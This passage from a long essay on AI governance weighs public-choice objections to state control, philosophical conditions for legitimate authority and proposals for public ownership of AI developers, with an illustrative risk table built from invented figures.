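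The result depends on harm growing faster than misuse. If each degree of misuse did 5 units of harm, the official at 2 would do 10 and the official at 8 would do 40. The average would be 25, the same as the harm the average official does. Brennan and Buchanan derive this faster growth from the economics of monopoly, where the loss to society rises with the square of the shortfall in output. Nobody has a similar formula for the abuse of AI, but the assumption is plausible. A government that uses AI to spy on ten journalists does serious harm. If it spies on all the journalists, judges and opposition politicians, it may also disable the people who could have exposed and stopped it.

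Powerful offices may also attract the wrong people. If a government auctioned a monopoly, the person who planned to exploit it most fully would probably bid highest. Brennan and Buchanan expect that, similarly, those who most want power over others will fight hardest for political office. By that reasoning, the more an office lets its holder do with AI, the less we should assume that the next holder will resemble the current one.

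However, restrictive rules can also stop good officials from doing useful things. Brennan and Buchanan concede that a balanced-budget rule might prevent a far-sighted government from stabilising the economy. With AI, officials might see a disaster coming but lack the power to prevent it. If the harm from delay also grows at an increasing rate, the same reasoning counts against restricting officials too tightly. A sensible designer would plan for both an official who abuses the power to halt a model and a developer who ignores a warning while officials wait for permission.

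Brennan and Buchanan insist on making the same assumptions about people in business and in politics, so their argument applies to companies as well as governments. One can't assume that a ministry is selfish and a laboratory public-spirited, then conclude that the laboratory should decide. They also show how a few selfish people can spoil cooperation among the rest. In one of their examples, a mildly altruistic person will cooperate only if she expects about nine in ten of the others to do so. A few selfish developers could undermine voluntary safety promises in the same way, which supports Amodei's case for a law.

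### The current objections to state control of AI

In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued against both nationalization and partial public ownership. Senator Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and the press had reported that Trump officials were discussing government shareholdings with developers. Thierer thinks that if the government owned part of the industry, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches succeed, and companies would try to please politicians instead of customers.

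He cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that state-owned firms suffer from politically motivated interference and can become channels for patronage and political finance. His American example is US Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A minister with a similar stake in an AI developer might demand changes to what its models say about the government.

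This is decent evidence about ownership. It shows that politicians use such stakes for political ends, though it doesn't show how often, or whether private owners of transformative AI would behave better. It has little bearing on an agency that tests models and owns nothing.

Thierer also argues that regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee. The economist Alfred Kahn warned in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry tends to identify the public interest with the health of the companies already in it. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that Congress should abolish it, and he helped bring that about. Anthropic and OpenAI could capture an AI licensing office in the same way if it came to rely on them for technical knowledge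 and its staff came to rely on them for future jobs.

But when Congress closed the board, it kept aircraft safety regulation under a different agency. The airline case is therefore good evidence against letting officials set prices and decide who may compete, but weak evidence against letting them test whether a product is safe. Thierer himself accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation as better ways to address concerns about AI.

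He worries most about speech. He quotes David Sacks, whom he describes as President Trump's AI czar, warning conservatives about "Central Government AI", a system with nearly total power over information and decisions. Sacks also says that nationalization would speed up a fusion of companies and government that is already under way. This warning comes from inside an administration that has itself taken stakes in about a dozen companies. But it is a prediction, and it applies best to a system that a government owns or directs. Requiring developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, for example, would not give officials control over what citizens read.

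McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the word "democratic", arguing that a democratic government acts through particular officials who belong to a temporary coalition, and that winning an election doesn't make them the same as the people. He sees companies as a defence against such officials, following the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that associations protect citizens too weak to resist the state alone. His example is Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

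McGarry is right that "the people" did not write the June order. His objection is weaker against a statute, because legislators from several parties can debate it in public and a later majority can repeal it. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon only because its managers chose to, whereas OpenAI signed a contract that allowed the military to use its technology for all lawful purposes.

Partly because of that contract, Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* would trust neither governments nor companies to protect liberty indefinitely. The libertarian magazine wants technical limits that officials cannot waive, modeled on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. A messaging company that uses it can't hand over the text even if the police order it to. Reason would like developers to similarly train AI models to refuse to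 help a government violate people's rights.

The comparison with encryption is weaker than it looks. Encryption protects a message because the company doesn't have the key, but an AI developer has its model and can retrain it or remove its safeguards. Anthropic lifted some safeguards for Mythos 5. If a company can lift a limit, a government may be able to force it to. Reason also calls for developers to make their models "more libertarian", which would leave a few companies to choose political values for everyone else.

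### What the replies can answer

Defenders of government oversight reply that private power can dominate people too. Huemer anticipates this reply and asks readers who distrust corporations to imagine one with trillions of dollars in revenue and a monopoly, which sends armed men to make people buy its product. He then asks whether they would trust it if every adult got one share and a vote for the board. He means the corporation to resemble a state, and the comparison is a clever answer to anyone who fears companies but trusts governments. But a developer with sole control of a transformative system could also come to resemble that corporation, without giving every adult a share.

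The reply also weakens Huemer's case for the stateless society he describes in the second half of his book. There, people would hire competing protection agencies, which would keep the peace because violence is expensive. An agency with an AI system that could defeat the others cheaply would lose that reason for restraint. Huemer could still be right that states lack authority, because the danger of private power doesn't give any government a right to be obeyed.

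The reply works against Thierer to the extent that competition does not limit developers. Many developers with similar models can limit one another, but not if one of them pulls far ahead. The reply does not work against Hume or Brennan and Buchanan, who would have us suspect the company's managers as much as the officials.

A second reply is that a disaster caused by unregulated AI would also destroy liberty. The victims of an engineered pandemic lose all their freedoms, and the survivors might live under emergency rule for years. This reply works well against Reason, which rejects regulation of AI as dangerous and counterproductive. A model that refused to spy for the government might still help a private customer make a virus. The reply works less well against Thierer, who accepts general regulation. It would still apply to him if the rules he had in mind only punished companies after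 harm occurred, since no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic.

Huemer can accept the point about accidents, because he allows force to prevent disasters. He would dispute whether the danger is serious enough in a given case. Someone has to decide whether a risk of one in a thousand justifies a halt, and his example of a sinking boat gives little help with that decision.

Suspicion of rulers is also at least as good a reason to constrain their power as to deny it to them. Hume, who wanted power divided, drew the same conclusion. Constraints are also a strong answer to Thierer's and Sacks's fears about censorship. Congress could let an agency test models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, but forbid it to consider political content and require it to convince a judge before any long halt. It would be better to deny officials any power that no outside body could check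 once they had it, and sole command of a transformative AI system might be such a power.

Constraints don't answer philosophical anarchism. If the other passengers take most of the bullets out of the armed man's gun, he is less dangerous, but he has no more right to rule the boat. Constraints could still help officials meet Huemer's standard for a particular order. A government that has to publish its evidence and defend it at a prompt hearing can show that a halt was necessary. The June order came without such evidence, so even if the danger was real, Anthropic had no way of knowing that the order was justified.

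## The case for legitimacy on conditions

Some philosophers think a government can have legitimate authority, but must earn each power separately by meeting certain conditions. Joseph Raz holds the best-known view of this kind. In *El problema de la autoridad* (2007), the Spanish version of a 2006 article, he expects that many governments, perhaps all, have less authority than they claim and than their citizens believe they have.

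Philosophers who take this approach disagree about the conditions, and two imaginary cases illustrate their differences. In the first, Congress passes a licensing law that requires developers to get an agency's approval before training or releasing a model above a certain capability. The agency publishes its standard, gives reasons for each refusal and has to defend them in court if the developer appeals. In the second, a president gathers the best researchers and most of the country's advanced chips in a classified facility to build the most capable model. The researchers are more careful than any company, but no statute mentions the project and only a few officials know it exists.

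Both cases are simpler than real ones would be. A real licensing office might end up serving the interests of the largest developers, and a real secret project might brief some legislators.

### Doing better by following orders

Raz calls his theory the service conception because he thinks an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people it commands. It must meet two conditions. The normal justification condition is that following the authority's directives helps you do what you already have reason to do. The independence condition is that getting the matter right is more important than deciding for yourself. Choosing a spouse often fails the independence condition, because in many cultures you can't enter a marriage properly unless you make the choice yourself. At the scene of an accident, by contrast, you may have a moral duty to follow whoever is coordinating the rescue.

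According to Kirby's *The Service Conception* (2017), Raz also requires an authority to base its directives on reasons that already apply to its subjects. A regulator that refused a licence because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president would fail this requirement, even if the model turned out to be dangerous.

One of Raz's examples, the law on the sale and use of medicines, is very close to AI licensing. He can better avoid endangering himself and others by following this law, because the experts behind it know more than he does and because he can count on other people to obey it too. The law doesn't make him take any drug, so he still makes the personal decision about treatment. But if it reflected the interests of drug companies instead of patients, it might have no authority over him.

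An AI agency could meet Raz's conditions in the same way. A developer might do better by complying even if it understood its own model better than the agency did, because the licence would also bind its rivals, who would then have less reason to race.

The secret project might also meet Raz's conditions. Suppose officials order a chip manufacturer to send its whole output to the facility without saying why. If the project is the safest builder, then by obeying, the manufacturer acts on its own reason to avoid a catastrophe. Neither condition requires a vote, a published rule or an appeal. A president who wanted the model mainly to crush his opponents would not be acting on reasons that apply to the manufacturer, but a competent and well-meaning president might be.

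Whether Raz would accept this result depends on a disputed part of his theory. In a passage that Kirby quotes, Raz adds that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", so that a reasonable inquiry would establish it. Otherwise people can't reliably tell whom to follow, and the authority can't help them do better. A citizen could look into a licensing agency's record, but no inquiry open to her would show that a project she has never heard of is well run. If this requirement is strict, the secret project has no authority over her.

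Kirby argues that Raz can't consistently hold to the requirement. Raz needs it to claim that people who obey an authority still rely on their own judgment, since they use that judgment to decide whom to obey. But he also defends governments that act on a true view of what makes a life good, even towards citizens who reject that view. Those citizens may not believe that such a government meets his conditions. If Raz drops the requirement to keep this defense, a good enough secret project could bind people who don't know about it.

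Other critics reject the basic idea. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, argues that the normal justification condition fails as a test of state legitimacy. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that Raz cannot explain why people have a reason beyond the quality of its results to comply with a democratic decision.

Rondel's objection matters for licensing as well as secret projects. If Congress set up an agency whose evaluators relied on outdated tests, Raz might deny the agency any authority over a developer that had better ones. The developer would still have to obey under Christiano's argument from equality.

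### Reasons people can accept and power they can contest

The American philosopher John Rawls cared more about what citizens could accept than about who judges best. Under his liberal principle, as Rost summarises it, political power is legitimate only when officials exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. The essentials are roughly the basic rights and the structure of government, and reasonable citizens are people willing to cooperate on fair terms with those who hold other views. Officials must also be able to justify their use of power with public reasons, which citizens can follow whatever their religion or philosophy.

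Rawls thought citizens could accept a law as legitimate even if they disagreed with it. Someone who wanted a complete ban on advanced AI could still accept the licensing law as legitimate if Congress passed it under a fair constitution. But legislators would have to defend the law with reasons such as the risk of pandemics or cyberattacks. A religious objection to thinking machines would not be enough, because citizens of other faiths would have no reason to accept it.

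Because the project is secret, citizens get no reasons for it that they could assess. Its defenders could reply that reasonable people accept intelligence agencies that work in secret, so they might also accept a constitution that allowed secret work on AI. This reply is fair if the public knows and approves the general rule, including what kinds of projects it permits and who checks them, and only the technical details stay secret. The president in the example has no such rule.

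The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the project for a different reason. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. State coercion avoids domination only if citizens have what Pettit calls "equally shared control" over those in power, including effective ways to contest their decisions. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate people who had no such control. A president with sole command of a transformative AI system would be in a similar position, because even if he never used it against his opponents, they would have to rely on his goodwill.

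A licensing office that could refuse applications at will would dominate developers in the same way. The duty to give reasons and the right of appeal are meant to prevent this. Pettit's idea also counts against leaving companies alone. A company with a transformative system could interfere in people's lives in ways they could not control, so state intervention could reduce the domination citizens face.

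To contest a decision, people have to be able to tell when it is arbitrary. Rost worries that they could not do so if an AI system governed them by reasoning that no human could follow. He also finds that several seemingly separate checks on such a system would fail together, because they all rely on the same human ability to oversee it. Secrecy could also make checks fail together, even if people made all the decisions and their reasoning was easy to follow. Legislators can't cut the budget of a project they don't know about, judges never receive a case about it, and journalists have nothing to investigate.

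Raz and Pettit would also disagree about authoritarian states. If China had a safety regulator with excellent evaluators, Raz could accept its authority over the release of dangerous models, at least if Chinese developers could find out how good it was. Pettit would say that the regulator still dominated the developers, because they have no independent court where they can contest its decisions. Rawls would have to ask whether reasonable citizens could endorse a constitution that keeps one party in power.

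### Why good ends are not enough

Lazar's three conditions concern what power is for, how people use it and who holds it. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that the first is not sufficient. Exercising power over people limits their freedom and puts them in an unequal relationship. It may also settle terms of common life that everyone should help settle. These objections apply whatever the power is for. A good purpose may outweigh them, but it can't remove them unless the right people also use the power in the right way.

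Lazar's example is contact tracing by smartphone during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google and Apple built a system that protected privacy by keeping the data decentralised, so it couldn't support the work of human contact tracers. Lazar leaves open whether the companies struck the right balance between privacy and health, but he objects that the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made the decision.

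Public officials make the decisions in the secret project. But Lazar thinks that people who exercise power need authority to do so within their own institution, and that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more its authority should come from those people. An election fought mainly on other issues gives a president only a weak mandate to build something that could change everyone's life.

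The secret project does worse when judged by how its officials use their power. Lazar draws on the rule of law, which requires officials to treat like cases alike and to let people understand and challenge decisions. People also need a way to have officials dismissed for persistent misconduct. A licensing law could provide for all of this, but the secret project could not even tell people that it had made a decision about them. On Lazar's view, the project may therefore have a good purpose but lack legitimate procedures and probably a proper mandate.

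### What outsiders can find out

Buchanan and Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) proposes a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, but most of the standard can also apply to a national agency. Keohane has adapted it to places where the state is weak. The standard has three main criteria.

An institution has minimal moral acceptability if it does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and freedom from slavery. It offers comparative benefit if it provides something people could not otherwise get, and if any feasible alternative that would do significantly better would be too burdensome to adopt. It has institutional integrity if its conduct does not depart grossly from its own rules and goals.

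Their example of failed integrity is the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. The worst charge against the UN was that its oversight bodies had not followed the procedures the UN had set for them.

Buchanan and Keohane hold that an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of the criteria it meets and the more fully it meets them. They do not treat the criteria as strict requirements.

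They recognise that outsiders usually can't tell whether an institution meets the criteria, and they compare the problem to buying a used car. If the seller won't let a mechanic look at it, the buyer can reasonably conclude that something is wrong. Likewise, if an institution persistently refuses to give outsiders the information they need to judge it, outsiders should presume that it is illegitimate until it shows otherwise.

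Under the licensing law, outsiders could compare each decision with the published standard. Researchers might notice that the agency had skipped a test, and a rival developer might know that the successful applicant had hired the agency's former head. Officials could not predict when someone would put such facts together. Buchanan and Keohane think this uncertainty gives officials a good reason to behave properly, even though they know far more about their own work than any outsider does.

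Nobody outside the secret project could make such comparisons. Its managers might answer for everything they did, but only to the president. Buchanan and Keohane similarly criticise the World Bank because it has been highly accountable to its biggest donors but not to the people its decisions affect. Outsiders must also be able to question who holds an institution to account and by what standard.

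Their presumption in favour of openness is strong, but a government can rebut it. Officials could withhold a model's instructions for making a pathogen, since publishing them would create the danger the project was meant to prevent. Hiding the project itself from Congress would be much harder to justify.

Buchanan and Keohane also allow that, in extraordinary circumstances, an institution may be legitimate even if it fails one or two of the criteria. There must be no feasible alternative, going without the institution must be bad enough, and it must be able and willing to correct its failings. A president might appeal to this exception if a rival state were months away from building a dangerous model. Pettit could agree that the emergency justified the project, but he would still say that the project dominated people.

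### A worked comparison of risks

Numbers make it easier to examine the claim that a secret project would be safer. The figures below are invented and show only how the comparison works. "Catastrophe" means an accident or misuse on a huge scale, and "seizure of power" means that whoever controls the AI uses it to take over the country.

| Arrangement | Risk of catastrophe | Risk of a seizure of power | Total |
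|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated firms | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| Secret state project | 3% | 8% | 11% |
| Licensing with divided control | 3.5% | 3% | 6.5% |

The totals add the two risks, treating both harms as equally bad. In this example, the secret project halves the risk of catastrophe but is still the worst choice because it quadruples the risk of a seizure of power. Its seizure risk would have to fall below 5% to beat unregulated firms, since 3% plus 5% equals the firms' 8%, and below 3.5% to beat licensing.

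Adding the risks slightly overstates the chance that at least one disaster happens, because both could happen. If the two risks were independent, the chances would be about 7.9% for the firms, 10.8% for the secret project and 6.4% for licensing, so the ranking would stay the same.

Whether the harms are equally bad matters much more. Some people would say that a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would be far worse than a dictatorship. Suppose a catastrophe is *w* times as bad as a seizure of power. The expected harm is then 6*w* + 2 for the firms, 3*w* + 8 for the secret project and 3.5*w* + 3 for licensing. The secret project has a lower expected harm than the firms if *w* is above 2, and a lower one than licensing if *w* is above 10. The firms have the lowest expected harm only if *w* is below 0.4, meaning that a seizure of power is more than two and a half times as bad as a catastrophe.

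Licensing could also lose its advantage if the agency worked badly. If the risk of catastrophe under licensing rose from 3.5% to 5%, the total would be 8%, the same as for unregulated firms. A defender of licensing therefore has to show that the agency would be good at its job.

For the secret project, the comparison depends mostly on the risk of a seizure of power. Outsiders would find this risk very hard to estimate, because only the insiders who might seize power would know who could give the system orders, what safeguards limited those orders and whether anyone had tried to get around them.

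### Why the lowest risk does not confer a right to rule

If new safeguards cut the project's risk of a seizure of power to 1%, its total risk would fall to 4%, the lowest of the three. That would help to justify the project. But if having the lowest total gave a project's owner the right to rule, anyone who achieved it would have that right. A foreign government whose project had a 4% total would gain authority over Americans, and so would a company that reached 4% without anyone's permission.

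The right would also change hands whenever someone revised an estimate. If a new study put the project's seizure risk at 4%, its total risk would be 7%, and the right would immediately pass to the licensing agency.

The totals also leave out that someone has to choose the value of *w*. Expertise about pandemics can't settle whether one would be ten times worse than a permanent dictatorship. If the president's advisers decide this in secret, everyone else has to live with their answer. Citizens who learned about the project later might admit that it had made them safer and still complain that nobody had asked them.

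Raz comes closest to accepting that good results are enough, but even he asks whether each person would do better by following the authority. A low total risk for the country can hide large differences between people. If the president had threatened a minority, its members might suffer most of the harm from a seizure of power, while a catastrophe would endanger everyone alike. For that minority, a smaller risk of catastrophe might not be worth a larger risk of tyranny, so the project could lack authority over them even if it had authority over their neighbours.

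Good results don't guarantee acceptance either. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, studies what makes people regard control of AI as rightful. He notes that social media gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but the public still came to question why a few firms should decide whose speech others see. He also cites research that people are more willing to accept a decision that goes against them if the authority explains it. An agency that explains why it refused a licence might therefore keep the developer's cooperation. A project that officials revealed after years of secrecy could face resistance even if it had worked well.

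### Too vague or too strict

Conditions on legitimacy may be too vague to restrain a government that wants to evade them. People can argue endlessly about which citizens are "reasonable" and when interference is "arbitrary". A president could say that any reasonable person with the same information would endorse a secret AI project, and nobody outside the project could prove him wrong. Governments could also choose whichever theory suited them. They might cite Raz to defend an expert project the public had never approved, then cite Rawls to defend a popular but incompetent licensing agency.

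Rost sets out six conditions for any proposal to let an AI system govern, including accountability and non-domination, and treats failure on any one of them as enough to reject the proposal. If governments had to meet every condition rather than choose among them, they would have much less room for evasion. But Rost admits that existing unelected institutions don't satisfy all six perfectly, so the same rule might disqualify a good central bank.

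Buchanan and Keohane's approach of counting successes is more forgiving, but it could let a government excuse a serious failure by pointing to its achievements elsewhere. They partly limit this by holding that an institution that abused human rights, for example, could not make up for it by gradually freeing trade. A similar limit for AI might be that no reduction in the risk of accidents could make up for hiding a project from the whole legislature.

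Their emphasis on information also helps with vagueness. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether an agency had cut the risk of catastrophe from 6% to 3.5%, but they could easily tell whether it had published the test results the law required. An agency might still publish hundreds of pages containing nothing useful, as the blogger thezvi fears developers will do with their risk reports. Buchanan and Keohane anticipate this problem by requiring that information be reasonably easy to obtain, properly interpreted, and delivered to people who have a motive to use it.

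The opposite worry, which defenders of the presumption share, is that the conditions are too strict for any state to meet in time. A legislature may need years to pass a law and staff an agency, while developers release new models every few months.

Buchanan and Keohane reply that legitimacy requires less than justice. People disagree deeply about what justice demands, so if everyone supported only the institutions they considered fully just, few institutions would get enough support to work. Even if everyone agreed, progress towards justice depends on effective institutions, so it would be self-defeating to withhold support until those institutions were just. Someone who thinks the profits from AI should belong to everyone could still accept a licensing agency that deals only with safety. She could call it legitimate but flawed and try to improve it.

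They also suggest supporting institutions that do not yet fully meet the standard but are making credible efforts to do so. A new agency with too few evaluators might therefore have the right to halt a dangerous model, as long as it gave its reasons and was trying to hire more.

Not every theorist can use this reply. Sleat (2015) argues in *Justice and Legitimacy in Contemporary Liberal Thought* that liberal philosophers have tended to treat the conditions of justice and legitimacy as the same, because they derive both from equal respect for persons. Anyone who does so will find it hard to call an unjust state legitimate, which probably rules out every existing state.

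Another difficulty is that Buchanan and Keohane set their lower standard for global institutions, which they note generally have no coercive power. A state can imprison a developer's managers, and a state that controlled transformative AI could do far more. It is reasonable to hold such a state to a higher standard than the World Trade Organization.

In tolerating flawed institutions, they also assume that someone will be able to correct them. Legislators could amend a bad licensing law or replace an agency's leaders. But if a president had sole command of a transformative system and promised to open it to scrutiny later, legislators might be unable to enforce that promise.

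## The case for public ownership and direct citizen control

A licensing agency can refuse to approve a model, but it can't tell a developer what to build instead. Even under a good licensing law, Anthropic and OpenAI would choose which abilities to train for, which customers to serve and which jobs to automate first. Advocates of public ownership think this would leave the most important decisions with the companies.

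Advocates of public ownership also complain that companies help to write the rules. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) cites a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, regulators could block a model's release only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms lawful. But he is right that a company subject to the rule proposed the threshold, and that people outside the laboratories can't see enough to judge it.

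Demand for public control also exists outside the United States. In September 2026, Italy's Five Star Movement called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from the influence of large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objected that the party had confused national control with state ownership. It argued that Italy could keep its data under Italian control and check that its systems were secure by using private Italian or European companies.

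### Income, votes and command

Ownership combines several rights, and three matter here. Income is a share of the company's profits. Votes let shareholders elect directors and approve or reject major decisions. Operational command is the power to tell staff what to build, where to run it and who may use it. A shopkeeper usually holds all three, but in a large company shareholders have the income and votes while managers have command.

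Governments can take these rights separately. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) describes how the Trump administration converted promised federal grants into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which gives the government a share in the company's gains. The government's stake in US Steel, which Thierer uses as an example, is valuable mainly for the control it gives. Current proposals for AI also differ in which rights they would transfer.

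| Proposal | Income | Votes | Operational command | What citizens get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% non-voting stake | 5% of any dividends | None | Company managers | A small payment or public fund |
| 50% voting stake | Half of any dividends | Half, cast by public commissioners | Company managers, with public directors on the board | An indirect say, through the politicians who choose the commissioners |
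| National laboratory | Any surplus | No shareholders | Public managers | An indirect say, through the government that runs it and the legislators who fund it |

Giving citizens votes on AI or command of it directly affects whether state authority is legitimate, while giving them income from it affects how fairly the gains are shared. Alaska's oil-funded Permanent Fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025, but residents got no say through that payment in where companies drill.

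### A small stake without votes

OpenAI has reportedly offered the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation. Sam Altman suggested that other leading American developers give up the same share, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). Divided among some 340 million Americans, OpenAI's stake would be worth about $125 per person. If the shares paid out 5% of their value a year, each person would receive about $6 a year.

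Kalash thinks a small, non-voting stake could help AI companies out of a "legitimacy crisis", by which he means public distrust, so his argument is about acceptance. He admits that companies might treat the stake as political insurance, since it would cost them less than an antitrust case or a forced break-up. Alex Karp, whose company Palantir sells software to armed forces, is blunter, saying that developers have started to talk about government involvement to escape lawsuits and steady their finances, according to Il Foglio. Karp offers no evidence of their motives, but a government could well hesitate to sue a company it partly owned.

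Kalash proposes that a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI hold the shares, and that the companies get no exemption from antitrust or liability law and no preference in public contracts. These safeguards would make the stake less harmful, but they wouldn't give citizens any say over what OpenAI builds. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* reports that a vote in Congress would probably be necessary, but that vote would authorize only the shareholding.

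### Half the votes

Senator Sanders wants the public to have votes as well as income. The bill he introduced in June 2026 would take half the equity of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical account from a free-market think tank, explains that the Treasury would receive its half as newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, so the stake of a founder who owned 20 would fall from 20% to 10%. The rule covers every class of share, so founders couldn't keep control through special shares with extra votes.

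Seven commissioners would vote the government's shares. According to a summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the president would nominate them from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and some seats would go to experts in AI safety or to representatives of labour and privacy interests. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They would also choose directors for each company, who would have to pursue these goals even at the expense of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue the directors for this.

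With exactly half the votes, the commissioners could defeat any proposal put to shareholders, but they would need support from at least one private shareholder to pass their own. This suits Sanders's aim, quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), of giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no". It does less for people who favor public ownership on the grounds that regulators can only say no. Managers would also keep day-to-day control, so the public directors might not hear about a risky training run until it had started.

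Citizens would have some influence over the veto, since they elect the politicians who choose the commissioners. But the veto would in one respect be harder to contest than a licence refusal. If public directors blocked a model in a board meeting, the government would not have issued an order, so the company might have no published standard to cite, no reasons to answer and no court to hear an appeal. Congress could fix part of this by requiring the commissioners to publish their votes and reasons.

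American Action Forum also worries that directors with the same instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies. The bill forbids the commissioners from coordinating how the companies compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. Coordination would be harmful if it kept prices high, but it might be useful if it got every developer to wait for the same safety test, as Amodei wants a law to require.

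### A government that profits from speed

A public shareholder also gains when the companies grow. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would cost $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, although he acknowledges that many AI companies aren't profitable. If private shareholders received the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year.

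The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the researcher Nathan Sanders share Senator Sanders's goals but think this arrangement would corrupt the government. They argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that officials whose fund doubled in value along with Nvidia would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. If a safety delay cut the value of all the companies by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion. If it still paid out 5%, each person's annual payment would fall by about $100, and a senator who supported the delay would have to explain that to voters.

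Their main example is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies. They say that this hasn't made the companies greener and that Norway's dependence on oil has held back its climate policy. But Norway also taxes oil production, so we can't tell from its experience how much of its reluctance to act on climate comes from owning shares. The two writers would rather tax AI, perhaps through data centres' energy use, but such a tax would also raise more money as the industry grew. It would probably tempt the state less than shares would to favour the industry's growth, because shares gain value as soon as investors expect growth, while tax revenue rises only once the growth happens.

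Defenders of the bill can reply that the commissioners would have five goals and that their directors could put safety above profit without fear of a lawsuit. This is a good answer to another of Schneier and Sanders's examples, American public pension funds, whose managers have a legal duty to seek returns. It is less convincing about the pressure on the politicians who choose the commissioners, and Thierer's evidence of political interference in state-owned firms suggests that this pressure would affect the directors too.

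The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026). Trump also wants public stakes in AI companies, but his officials have talked mostly about the income. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the shares to finance Trump Accounts. Politicians who support a public stake may therefore disagree about whether it should give the public any control.

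### Who built it and who bears the effects

Supporters of public ownership often start with how developers train their models. In Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Dustin Guastella argues that AI depends on humanity's collective work, so the public built it and should own it. Reason replies that influence does not create ownership. A novelist who has learned from a thousand earlier novels doesn't owe their authors shares in her book.

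Even if training on people's work creates a debt, that debt supports a claim to payment more clearly than a claim to a vote. It also wouldn't be owed especially to Americans, because developers used writing from all over the world. Jacobin's *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* reports that the economist Cecilia Rikap calls American nationalization a "nationalist trap" for this reason.

A better reason for giving people votes is that they will live with the effects. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if executives are right about how many livelihoods their products will destroy, they can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. This argument applies regardless of who wrote the training data, but it works only if the votes would give those people some influence over the decisions.

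### National laboratories

Two months after criticising the 50% stake, Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed full public ownership for companies that fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they note that new models lose their value within months and that open-source and Chinese competitors give away models nearly as good. If investors gave up on OpenAI and Anthropic, the government would take over both and split each in two. National laboratories under congressional oversight would do the research. Local or regional utilities would run the computers, as they now run water and electricity, and regulators would control their prices.

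The laboratories would use properly licensed training data, take no advertising and aim to build useful tools instead of artificial general intelligence. Investors and executives would get no generous exit payouts, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories.

This plan avoids the problem with the 50% stake because a laboratory has no share price that officials could profit from raising. It also gives the public control over the laboratory's operations. Congress could choose to fund research on a vaccine instead of an advertising tool, and no licensing agency can make that choice.

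But the plan applies only if the companies fail. A company about to build a transformative system would probably have plenty of investors, so it would probably stay outside the plan, though it is the one citizens would most need to control. Low pay could also defeat the plan's purpose. Schneier and Sanders accept that unhappy researchers may leave for any remaining private laboratories, but those laboratories might then build the most capable models.

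The executive branch would probably run the laboratories from day to day. Several commenters on Schneier's site objected that the current administration would not use the laboratories for the public good. Legislators and outside researchers could catch some abuses if a laboratory published its methods and test results. A classified laboratory could come to resemble the secret project in the previous section, even if Congress had created it openly.

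In June the same two writers had suggested a more modest "public option", in which governments build their own models and leave private companies in private hands. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model that researchers trained on licensed data with public supercomputers. It performs worse than the leading American models, but the writers rate it far higher on transparency and compliance with European law. A public option lets citizens choose a model whose developers answer to public institutions, but it places no new limits on reckless private developers.

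### Seizing the companies

Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues that the state should take over the companies without waiting for them to fail, and that their owners should get nothing. He was responding to readers who took his October column as a call for a bailout. He had not known that France paid large sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. He calls the matter "a sovereignty question" and wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to obtain test results.

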